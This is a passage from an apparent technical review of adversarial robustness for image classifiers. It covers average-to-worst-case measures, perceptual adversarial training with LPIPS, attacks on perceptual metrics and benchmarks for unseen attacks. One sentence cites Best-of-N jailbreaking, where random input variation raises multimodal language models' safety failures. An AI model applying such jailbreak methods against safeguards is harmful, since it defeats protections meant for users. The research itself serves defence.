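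### Measures between the average and the worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a sliding scale in place of a cut-off:

$$\|\ell\|_q = \left(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}\left[\ell(\delta)^q\right]\right)^{1/q}$$

At $q = 1$ this is the mean loss, and as $q$ grows it approaches the maximum. The 100 invented losses from earlier give 0.34 at $q=1$, 0.77 at $q=2$, 3.19 at $q=10$ and 4.77 at $q=100$. Robey and colleagues object that $q$ is hard to interpret, whereas $\rho$ is the share of perturbations the developer is willing to ignore. A developer can therefore explain a $\rho$ of 1% to a customer, but probably not a $q$ of 100.

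The scale is also hard to measure at high $q$, because rare perturbations with a high loss dominate the result and a random sample usually misses them. Rice and colleagues used path sampling, which begins with ordinary random draws and gradually shifts towards perturbations with a higher loss. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses sampled along the way. They compared this with 500 ordinary random draws on CIFAR-10, using an L-infinity ball of radius 0.03.

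| Training | Mean loss | $q=1{,}000$, random draws | $q=1{,}000$, path sampling | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 1.22 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random noise | 0.41 | 0.76 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

With 500 draws and a $q$ of 1,000, the random estimate is within 1% of the highest loss drawn, so the third column is close to the result of a worst-of-500 attack. The average loss in that column is 1.22, compared with 18.14 for the gradient attack, which used a similar number of tries (50 steps from each of ten starting points).

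For transformations with few parameters, the gap was much smaller, so random sampling is a reasonable way to search rotations even though it is very poor for pixel noise. When Rice and colleagues repeated the comparison with flips, small rotations, scaling and cropping, 500 random draws gave a loss of 3.87 for a model with ordinary training. The highest loss their path sampler found was 5.63 on average, though the true worst case could be higher.

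Rice and colleagues also trained MNIST models on these measures. At $q = 1{,}000$, training with path sampling gave a loss under attack of 1.65, compared with 3.49 for random draws at the same $q$ and 0.27 for ordinary adversarial training.

### When an adversary chooses the transformation

The calculation behind the basic test also applies to an attacker who samples transformations at random. If a model fails on 1% of the transformations of an image, an attacker who makes 299 independent tries will find a failure with probability $1 - 0.99^{299}$, or about 95%. The attacker needs a way to see whether a try worked, but doesn't need gradients or any knowledge of the model.

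Two models can have the same overall failure rate of 1% but differ in how vulnerable each image is. One might fail on every transformation of one image in 100, and the other on 1% of the transformations of every image. An attacker who has a particular image in mind and tries 299 random transformations has a 1% chance of success against the first model and a 95% chance against the second. A test that draws a new image each time can't distinguish these models, which is a good reason to prefer the per-image measure that Robey and colleagues used.

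Training on the worst of $k$ random transformations is the simplest way to make sampling more like a search. With $k = 1$ it is plain augmentation, and as $k$ grows it approaches adversarial training. If a share $s$ of the transformation settings cause failures, $k$ draws include at least one failure with probability $1-(1-s)^k$. Ten draws include a failure 65% of the time when $s$ is 10%, but 10% of the time when $s$ is 1%. Worst-of-ten training should therefore fix common failures but leave many rare ones.

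Engstrom and colleagues' results fit that expectation. On ImageNet, worst-of-ten training beat plain augmentation by about 20 points under grid search. On CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues also trained on a wider range than they tested, and tried a defence that classifies several randomly altered copies of each input and takes a majority vote.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Random rotation and shift | Worst on the grid | Worst on the grid, with voting |
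|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, up to 30° | 90.9% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| Augmentation, up to 40° | 91.2% | 61.7% | 76.5% |
| Worst of ten, up to 30° | 92.4% | 69.2% | 77.3% |
| Worst of ten, up to 40° | 92.1% | 71.2% | 81.5% |

All four models perform equally well under random transformations, so a sampling test could not have ranked them. Voting helps because it gives the attacker less control: after the attacker picks the angle, the defender adds a random rotation of up to 15 degrees and a small shift to each copy. Even with both defences, accuracy was more than ten points lower under search than under random transformations.

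The problem extends beyond image classifiers to multimodal language models. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) found in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that repeatedly varying inputs at random increases these models' safety failures across text, images and audio.

### Learning from an attack instead of a distribution

If an adversary chooses the transformation, the developer could learn from attacks instead of using a distribution over transformations. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) asked what a learner can guarantee without a description of the perturbation set. In their main setting, the learner has a perfect attack oracle. Given a model and a labelled example, the oracle either confirms that no allowed perturbation causes an error or returns one that does.

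Their simplest algorithm goes through the training examples in turn and queries the oracle about each. When the oracle returns a perturbation, the algorithm updates the model on it and carries on, until every training example passes. If some model in the class is perfectly robust, the result has a robust error of at most $\epsilon$ on new examples, with probability $1-\delta$, after a number of examples proportional to

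$$\frac{\mathrm{lit}(\mathcal{H}) + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $\mathrm{lit}(\mathcal{H})$ is the Littlestone dimension of the model class, the number of mistakes an opponent can force even the best learner to make when examples arrive one at a time. If the model is a cut-off with 1,024 possible positions on a scale, a learner that always guesses the middle halves the remaining positions with each mistake, so the dimension is 10. If the cut-off can be any real number, the dimension is infinite, and Montasser and colleagues proved that no learner can succeed with such a class in this setting. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has a finite dimension, but the best general upper bound on it is 32 million.

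This guarantee is stronger than a sampling bound because it covers every perturbation in the set, including the rare ones. But it requires the oracle, and someone has to program the perturbation set into it. Montasser and colleagues accept that a perfect attack is usually intractable even for simple sets, so they also studied imperfect attacks. In that case, the guarantee covers only future attacks by the same attacker, and only if the attacker does not learn or adapt.

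In a third setting, the learner watches a real attacker and updates after each successful attack, once it has learned the correct label. The number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension, whatever the attacker does, again provided that the class contains a perfectly robust model. This bound is useful for 1,024 cut-offs, but for a large network it could be in the millions.

Guarantees are easier to prove for random perturbations, at least when the list of possible perturbations is finite. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) proves that, with $K$ possible perturbations, the number of examples needed to train a model that withstands most of them grows only with $\ln K$, a term that doubles when $K$ goes from a thousand to a million.

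### Limits on attempts and one-in-a-million failure rates

A proponent of sampling can reply that a system need not allow an attacker 299 tries, and that the 1% failure rate was only an example. With a limit of ten tries, a 1% failure rate gives the attacker a 9.6% chance of success. If the failure rate is one in a million, even 299 tries give the attacker only a 0.03% chance.

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $10^{-6}$ takes $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1 - 10^{-6})$, or 2,995,731, random samples without a failure. At a thousand images a second, this takes about 50 minutes. Showing that the rate is below $\epsilon$ takes roughly $3/\epsilon$ samples, so each tenfold reduction in $\epsilon$ requires ten times as many.

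The test takes little computing, but it is hard to pass. A model whose true failure rate is half the one-in-a-million limit would pass only 22% of the time, and to pass 95% of the time, a model needs a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the limit. The test also needs about three million different images. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and applying 300 transformations to each would produce enough pairs, but the result would apply only to those 10,000 images, not to new ones. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues point to specialised estimators for very rare failures, which can reduce the number of runs.

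Limits on attempts work only if the defender can enforce them. An attacker with 100,000 accounts and ten tries on each has a million tries. If each try has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63%. An attacker with a copy of the model can search offline and submit only the input that works. The failure rate under random noise is almost irrelevant against a gradient search, under which the probabilistically robust model had 0.7% accuracy. The reply is therefore convincing for accidents, and for attackers who can only guess and whose guesses the service can limit.

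### What data on real use would settle the distribution

Campi and Garatti note that the probabilities can be the real frequencies of events or the importance someone assigns to them. The arithmetic is the same either way, but only real frequencies support a claim about how often a deployed model will fail. The experiments above used distributions chosen for convenience, mostly uniform or Gaussian pixel noise, and no camera produces noise like that.

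The failure rate can depend heavily on the choice of sampling distribution $P$. If real use follows a distribution $Q$ whose density is never more than $C$ times that of $P$, the failure rate under $Q$ is at most $C$ times the rate under $P$. Suppose a developer tests rotations drawn uniformly from 30 degrees either way and shows that the failure rate is below 1%. If the tilts in users' photographs are spread evenly within 3 degrees either way, $C$ is 10 and the real failure rate could be almost 10%. If some photographs are upside down, no finite $C$ exists and the test gives no guarantee for them.

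To settle the question for accidental variation, a developer would need a random sample of real inputs with correct labels and measurements of properties such as tilt, blur, lighting and compression. The developer would have to measure these properties together on each input, because dark photographs also tend to be blurred, and multiplying separate distributions would underestimate how often that combination occurs. User complaints can't replace this sample because they over-represent noticeable failures. The sample would also have to cover different devices, places and seasons, and the developer would have to repeat it as these change. A claim about one-in-a-million failures would require millions of inputs, because a smaller sample provides almost no information about conditions that rare.

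For attackers, the relevant data are records of complete attempts, covering how many tries each person makes, what they change after a failure, and whether they share what works. These records could show whether a limit of ten tries holds in practice. They would be less useful for fixing $P$, because attackers respond to the model they face, and retraining it on their past attempts gives them a reason to try something else.

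## The case for training against one broad perceptual set

To avoid having to list perturbations or choose a distribution to sample them from, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed training against a single set that contains every image within a small perceptual distance of the original, however an attacker produces it. The set would include images with faint noise, slight warping or subtle recolouring, and the developer wouldn't have to think of these changes in advance.

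The argument depends on containment. If all the alterations $T(x)$ that an attacker can make lie inside the training set $S(x)$, then

$$\max_{x' \in T(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)$$

because $S(x)$ includes every image in $T(x)$. A model with a low worst-case loss over $S(x)$ therefore also has a low worst-case loss under that attack. This works only if the set really contains the attacker's alterations and the model really is robust to the whole set.

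### How LPIPS measures a difference

As a stand-in for human judgement, Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity. It runs both images through an image classifier and compares the activations, which are the numbers that each layer passes to the next. (It works only on images, so sound needs a different distance.)

At each position in a layer, the network has several channels that respond to different patterns. LPIPS scales the responses at each position so that together they have length 1, divides them by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, and joins the results from all the layers into one long vector $\phi(x)$:

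$$\phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1 h_1}}, \dots, \frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_L h_L}}\right), \qquad d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

Here $\hat g_l$ stands for the scaled activations of layer $l$, and $w_l$ and $h_l$ are the layer's width and height.

Suppose a network has one layer, one position and two channels, and an image gives activations of (3, 4). LPIPS scales these to unit length, giving (0.6, 0.8). An altered image with activations of (4, 3) becomes (0.8, 0.6), so its distance from the original is $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.04}$, or about 0.28. An altered image with activations of (6, 8) has a distance of zero, because scaling removes the overall strength of the responses and keeps only their pattern.

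The network that computes the distance can be either a separate one, such as the older image classifier AlexNet, or the classifier being trained, in which case the distance changes as the classifier learns. With AlexNet, LPIPS uses five layers whose activations are never negative, so the distance can't exceed $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

### The Lagrangian attack and its fast version

Projecting an image back into an Lp ball takes one line of arithmetic, but projecting it into an LPIPS set is hard because a neural network defines the boundary. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) replaces the hard limit with a penalty:

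$$\max_{x'}\;\; \mathcal{L}(x', y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x, x') - \epsilon\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one, so it is positive when the classifier is wrong. The penalty is zero while the image stays within the limit $\epsilon$. If the limit is 0.5 and the image is at a distance of 0.6, the penalty is 0.001 with $\lambda = 0.01$ and 10 with $\lambda = 100$.

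LPA starts from the original image plus a little random noise and follows the gradient of this expression. Before each step, it measures how quickly LPIPS changes in that direction and sets the step size to cover a chosen perceptual distance, which shrinks from $\epsilon$ to a tenth of $\epsilon$ over the search. LPA repeats the search five times, beginning with $\lambda = 0.01$ and multiplying it by ten after any search that ends outside the limit. If the final image is still outside, LPA approximately projects it back within the limit.

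That is too slow for training, so Laidlaw and colleagues made a faster version, Fast-LPA. It runs a single search, raising $\lambda$ from about 1 to 10, and skips the final projection. When the classifier is also used to compute the perceptual distance, ten steps take 21 forward and 11 backward passes, compared with ten of each for a ten-step PGD attack.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses Fast-LPA in the usual min-max loop. For each batch, it attacks only the images that the classifier already gets right, then updates the parameters using the original labels. Attacking every image raised union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 21.9% to 26.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82.4% to 74.5%.

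### The human study

To check whether LPIPS matches what people see, Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 image pairs through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each pair consisted of an ImageNet-100 photograph and a version altered by one of seven attacks at one of three strengths. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and the other image for a second, and then answered whether the two were the same. As a check, the study also included pairs of identical images, which participants called different 4.1% of the time.

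LPIPS computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed an attack. L2 distance did worse than LPIPS computed with an untrained network. This is good evidence that LPIPS can put different kinds of attack on a common scale, which Lp distances can't do. But the correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so LPIPS could still be badly wrong about individual images.

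The study also shows that people sometimes noticed the supposedly "imperceptible" attacks in the main tests. At the medium strength used for ImageNet-100, they noticed L-infinity noise 11% of the time, warping 17%, LPA 27% and recolouring 42%.

### Results on ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10

The union column below covers L2 noise, L-infinity noise, warping, recolouring and JPEG-based distortion. The PAT models did not train on any of these attacks.

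| Training on ImageNet-100 | Unaltered images | Union of five attacks | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity noise | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 noise | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT, classifier's own distance | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 75.7% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

PAT's best union accuracy was 32.5%, more than two and a half times that of L2 training. Accuracy on unaltered images fell sharply, from 89.1% to 72.6%, but most of that drop comes from adversarial training in general. The AlexNet version matched L2 training's accuracy on unaltered images and doubled its union accuracy. Training took about five days on four GPUs.

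On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet version reached 27.8% accuracy against the union of four attacks but only 71.6% on unaltered images. The version that used the classifier's own distance reached 21.9% against the union and 82.4% on unaltered images. Max training on the four attacks did about as well as this second version but took four times as long. So on CIFAR-10, PAT was better than training on a list of attacks mainly because it needed less computation and didn't require a list.

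The PAT models had not trained on the five attack procedures, but the altered images were not far from the perceptual set used in training. For the AlexNet version on CIFAR-10, the average test attack had an LPIPS distance only 13% above the training limit. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) points out that the LPIPS attack contains a large portion of the test attacks. The method is meant to work this way, but the results are therefore weak evidence about alterations well outside the set.

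Obvious changes that leave the correct label unchanged, such as thick fog or a sticker on an object, are well outside the perceptual set. A developer could raise $\epsilon$ to include them, but the set would then also include images that people would label differently.

### Why robustness to the whole set remains out of reach

LPA reduced the best ImageNet-100 model to 2.4% accuracy. The CIFAR-10 result is even harder to dismiss, because every image LPA used was inside the set that training was supposed to cover. The AlexNet version trained with a limit of 1, and LPA with a limit of 0.5 still reduced its accuracy to 9.8%.

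This undermines the containment argument, which requires a low worst-case loss over the whole set. PAT's robustness to noise, warping and recolouring is a useful experimental result, but containment can't guarantee it. The worst-case loss is probably high partly because the training attack was weak. Fast-LPA took ten steps in training, while the test attack took 40 in each of its five searches.

Dai and colleagues improved on PAT by making the model's internal features more stable. They defined variation as the largest difference between the features $h$ of any two altered versions of an image, averaged over images:

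$$V(h, T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2\right]$$

They proved that moving from the perturbation set used in training to a larger attack set $T$ raises the worst-case loss by at most a constant times $V(h, T)$, the variation of the model $h$ over $T$. The developer doesn't know $T$, so the method penalises variation over the training perturbations and relies on this also reducing variation over $T$. They proved that the two are linked for linear features and Lp noise, but say it is unclear whether this holds for neural networks.

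The table shows CIFAR-10 results for models that use the AlexNet distance. LPA has a limit of 0.5 in every row.

| Training limit | Variation penalty | Unaltered images | Union of four attacks | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no | 86.6% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | yes | 85.1% | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| 1.0 | no | 71.6% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| 1.0 | yes | 72.5% | 28.8% | 30.8% |

At the larger limit, the penalty tripled accuracy under LPA and added one point of union accuracy. The result at the smaller limit is more impressive, because the model came within three points of PAT's best union accuracy while classifying 85.1% of unaltered images correctly, compared with PAT's 71.6%. Much of PAT's loss in ordinary accuracy is evidently avoidable. But accuracy under LPA is still about 30%, which is far from robustness to the whole set.

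In the table, union accuracy also depends heavily on the limit $\epsilon$. Without the penalty, doubling $\epsilon$ raised union accuracy from 2.1% to 27.8%. Laidlaw and colleagues found that lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 cut union accuracy from 21.9% to 4.9% when the classifier computed its own distance. A developer who chooses PAT to avoid writing a list of attacks still has to set $\epsilon$, and probably needs some attacks to test it with.

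### Cheaper training and common corruptions

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, removed the most expensive part of the search. PAT looks for an altered image whose activations stay close to the original's. Their method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), alters the activations directly, even if no image could produce the result. For a distance based on one layer, with $h$ now standing for the rest of the network after that layer, the inner problem becomes

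$$\max_{\|\tilde\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(h(\phi(x) + \tilde\delta),\, y\big)$$

Every altered image within the limit corresponds to some allowed $\tilde\delta$, so the exact maximum over $\tilde\delta$ is at least as high as the one PAT seeks. RLAT approximates the maximum over $\tilde\delta$ in a single step. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours with RLAT, compared with 9.4 for PAT and 0.8 for ordinary training.

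Kireev and colleagues tested their models on random fog, blur, noise and other common corruptions instead of searching for the worst case. On CIFAR-10, RLAT scored 84.1%, L2 training 83.4%, PAT 80.6% and ordinary training 74.6%. On ImageNet-100, PAT scored 45.2% and ordinary training 47.5%.

Laidlaw and colleagues had reported that PAT improves robustness to these corruptions. Both findings can be right, because they measured how much the error rate rises compared with unaltered images. In Kireev and colleagues' ImageNet-100 tests, corruption lowered the PAT model's accuracy by 26 points and the ordinary model's by 39, but the PAT model started 15 points lower. For a developer who mainly wants correct answers on bad photographs, accuracy on the corrupted images matters more, and PAT is a poor choice.

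### Errors in the distance itself

LPIPS depends on a neural network, and attackers can fool neural networks. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested this on BAPPS, a dataset in which people judge which of two distorted images is closer to an original. They kept only the comparisons with unanimous judgments. AlexNet-based LPIPS matched the human judgment on 11,303 of these, or 92%. Ghildyal and Liu then altered the closer image to make LPIPS rate the other one as closer.

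A PGD attack that changed each pixel value by at most about 4 on the 0 to 255 scale reversed 78% of those correct judgements. Changing a single pixel reversed 82%. Plain L2 distance was less accurate before the attack, but PGD reversed only 24% of its correct judgements.

Errors in the LPIPS distance can harm training in two ways. If LPIPS overestimates a difference that people can't see, the altered image falls outside the set and training leaves it out. Ghildyal and Liu's attacks cause this error. If LPIPS underestimates a difference, the set may include images that show something else, and training on them teaches the model to keep a label that is no longer correct.

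Several groups have built distances that are harder to manipulate with adversarial noise. *R-LPIPS* (2023) applies adversarial training to LPIPS. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) used a network whose output can't change by more than the L2 size of the change in its input, which provably limits how much small noise can change the distance.

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, so that L-infinity noise barely changes an image's representation. They then used the angle between two representations as the distance. The table shows how often each distance agreed with people about which of two images was closer to a reference, before and after an attack with a limit of 4. DreamSim is an accurate distance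 with no protection against attacks.

| Distance | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

Robust CLIP does very well on NIGHTS, which compares synthetic images that differ in things like pose, shape and number of objects. BAPPS compares distorted versions of the same picture, which is closer to what PAT needs, and the attack still reverses most of the correct answers on it. The BAPPS figures somewhat overstate the problem, because close calls are easy to reverse and people were unanimous on only about a third of the comparisons in its validation set.

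Croce and colleagues tested the distance but did not use it to train classifiers against a perceptual set. Running PAT with robust CLIP in place of LPIPS would show whether a better distance also improves union accuracy.

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures of how visible an attack is, including LPIPS, because image-quality measures can disagree about adversarial images and attackers can target them. Using several measures is sensible for evaluation but harder in training, where the attack needs a definite boundary.

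### Learning the set from pairs of images

The trained generators of Wong and Kolter offer another way to define one broad set, and they can include obvious changes such as fog. Each generator $g$ is part of a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns from pairs of images to turn an original and a short code into an altered image. Its set is:

$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,u,\; \|u\|_2 \le \epsilon \,\}$$

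A third part of the network outputs the centre $\mu(x)$ and scale $\sigma(x)$ of the codes for each image. An ordinary L2 attack can then search over $u$.

Wong and Kolter proved that if the autoencoder trains well enough, the set contains a close approximation of the real altered image in a pair. They also proved that random codes produce images close to that altered image on average, so a developer can use the same generator for random augmentation.

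They trained a generator on CIFAR-10 images with 12 severe corruptions and held out three others, one each from the weather, blur and digital categories. The last two columns show accuracy under attacks inside the learned set, with limits that cover half and three quarters of the codes for real corruptions.

| Training | Unaltered | 12 corruptions | Three held back | Attack, half | Attack, three quarters |
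|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| L2 noise | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
| Corrupted images themselves | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial search in the set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

Adversarial training in the learned set lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than one point. On the held-back corruptions, it beat training on the corrupted images by almost five points. Nearly all of that gain came from the generator, since random samples did about as well as adversarial search. Adversarial search did help under attack, but those attacks used the same generator as training, which favours models trained with it.

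Wong and Kolter also learned a set of lighting changes from about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. In labeling the materials in each scene, adversarial training scored 35.4% under the strongest attack, compared with 27.1% for training on the photographs themselves. On real lighting changes, adversarial training scored lower, at 41.7% compared with 45.2%.

Software can produce the training pairs for digital blur, but for real lighting changes someone has to photograph each scene under different lighting. The proof covers only alterations like those in the pairs, so it offers no assurance about rain if the set was learned from lighting changes. The generator can also produce images that no real change would cause, and the definition doesn't exclude them.

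### Attributes and natural transformations

A developer doesn't need paired photographs if they can name what may change and have a program that changes it. Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations*, searched over attributes such as an object's size or position. The program has to be differentiable so that a gradient can guide the search. They used a formula for rotation and scaling, and a generative adversarial network (GAN) for changes to objects. A GAN is an image generator trained against a second network that learns to detect generated images.

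In one experiment, a classifier predicted the colour of a single block. The training images showed only some combinations of the other attributes, such as small blocks in the northwest and large ones in the southeast, while the test images showed new combinations. The GAN learned from the training images alone to change the block's size, shape, material and position.

Gokhale and colleagues state their goal as a worst case over attributes, but their algorithm searches for images that the classifier still gets right and whose attributes and internal features differ as much as possible from the original's. It does not specifically search for images that the classifier gets wrong. This adds variety to the training data, and the method beat their baselines on blocks, rotated digits and corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

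In *Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2021) did search for images with a high loss. Their method, NaTra, uses a GAN trained on faces or scenes and an encoder that finds the codes from which the GAN can rebuild a given photograph. A statistical analysis of the codes identifies directions that correspond to visible changes, such as turning a head or altering the light. The attack moves the codes along these directions within a fixed limit, and the model trains on the resulting images with their original labels.

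Attribute-guided training can't represent a change that nobody named or that the program can't make. NaTra finds its directions without labels, but someone still has to check that they don't change the correct answer. A new hairstyle should not matter to a face recogniser, but a new face shape might turn the picture into one of someone else. NaTra is also limited to what its GAN can generate. If the GAN can't rebuild an unusual photograph accurately, the training image will contain reconstruction errors as well as the intended change.

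## Whether robustness carries over to perturbations left out of training

A list of attacks, a random sample and a perceptual set all leave out some changes that will occur when a model is used. Except in the few cases covered by a proof, the developer relies on robustness carrying over to those changes. Researchers measure this with unseen attacks, which use types of perturbation left out of training. In most experiments, robustness carries over fairly well between perturbations that change an image in similar ways, but poorly between those that don't.

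### Transfer between five perturbation types

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained each of their ImageNet-100 models on a single perturbation type and tested it on five: noise in the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, elastic warping, and distortion of an image's JPEG encoding. Each type came in six or seven strengths, for a total of 32 attacks.

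Training on strong elastic warping made the models better at resisting strong warping and worse at resisting the other perturbations. Robustness carried over better from training on L2 noise than from training on L-infinity noise, although L-infinity is the more common choice. Models trained on L2 noise were slightly less accurate under L-infinity attacks but more accurate under all the others.

A model may seem robust to an unseen type of perturbation only because the test attack is weak. Kang and colleagues therefore chose a range of attack strengths for each type. At the weakest setting, a model trained on that type was about as accurate as an ordinary model is on unaltered images. At the strongest, the attack either substantially reduced accuracy, even for a model trained on that type, or altered the images enough to confuse people. When the researchers deliberately used mismatched ranges,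 L1 noise and warping looked like stronger attacks than they were.

### ImageNet-UA and the score for unseen attacks

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) turned this approach into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. They added adversarial fog, snow and Gabor noise (a texture of small wavy stripes) to the five earlier types, and trained 48 models against the eight attacks. Developers may train on L2 and L-infinity noise, but the other six attacks are for testing only.

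The score for an attack $A$ compares the model with specialists trained on that attack:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

$\mathrm{Acc}$ is the model's accuracy at strength $\epsilon_k$, and $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the best accuracy that training on $A$ achieves at that strength. If $\mathrm{Acc}$ averages 30% over the six strengths and $\mathrm{ATA}$ averages 60%, the score is 50. The unseen score is the mean score over the six attacks used only for testing.

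| Training on ImageNet-100 | Unaltered images | L-infinity score | L2 score | Unseen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, limit 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |
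| L-infinity 16 and L2 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

L2 training raised the score on unseen perturbations from 14.0 to 50.7. Scores improved substantially even for perturbations unlike L2 noise, including warping, snow and Gabor noise, though not for fog. Models trained on a specific attack still do much better against that attack, scoring above 80.

Adding L-infinity noise to the training doubled the computation but raised the best score on unseen perturbations only to 50.9. A second perturbation type may therefore add almost nothing if it resembles the first.

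The L-infinity rows are more worrying, because raising the training limit from 4 to 16 increased the L-infinity score by 17 points but lowered the unseen score by almost five. A developer who tested only on L-infinity noise would have preferred the model trained at 16, although it was also worse on unaltered images. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the model fitting L-infinity distortions heavily at the expense of generalisation.

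Networks can gain some robustness to unseen perturbations without adversarial training. AugMix, which randomly mixes simple image changes, raised the unseen score of a standard network from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered images. Training a larger network on about a billion additional images raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0.

### The 2023 version, with eighteen new attacks

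Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues largely rewrote *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* in 2023. The new version has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Eight of the nineteen form the core test: JPEG distortion, elastic warping, snow, Gabor noise, pixelation, wood grain, coloured polygons and a glitch effect that shifts the colours in horizontal bars. A gradient search adjusts each attack's hidden settings, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, to cause errors.

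The new score is the mean accuracy over the eight core attacks at medium strength. A human study checked whether attacks at this strength preserve the content of the images. The score uses all thousand ImageNet classes and isn't comparable with the 2019 score. The last four columns of the table show individual attacks.

| Model | Unaltered images | Mean of eight | JPEG | Warping | Snow | Polygons |
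|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity noise | 54.5% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 15.6% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, L2 noise | 56.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 11.9% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base, L-infinity noise | 76.8% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 26.3% | 27.1% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 42.6% | 14.2% | 46.2% |

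L2 training again did better overall than L-infinity training on the same network, but its whole lead comes from JPEG distortion. Over the other seven attacks, the L2 model averages 10.2% and the L-infinity model 10.4%. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the baseline. Neither model withstands the coloured polygons, so the choice between the two norms matters much less than the overall averages suggest.

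The best model in the table is DINOv2, a large vision model that learned general features from unlabelled images. Its result suggests that a developer may gain more coverage from a better starting model than from a better selection of perturbations. However, its mean is only two points higher than that of ViT-base, a smaller network adversarially trained with L-infinity noise. The two models also fail on different attacks, so combining large-scale pre-training with adversarial training seems worth trying. The models in the table are from 2023, and all of them misclassified most of the attacked images.

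Kaufmann and colleagues found that combining methods helps. On CIFAR-10, adding PixMix, a form of data augmentation, to L-infinity training raised mean accuracy from 37.3% to 45.1%. On ImageNet-100, perceptual adversarial training reached 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best training on Lp noise. Adding a penalty on unstable features to perceptual adversarial training raised its result to 29.5%.

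They also report an increase from 21.4% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10 for Madaan and colleagues' learned-noise method, which trains on three norms. That comparison is hard to interpret because elsewhere they list a CIFAR-10 model trained on L2 noise alone at 45.8%, and the gain over that model would be about five points.

### Average and worst-case results on MultiRobustBench

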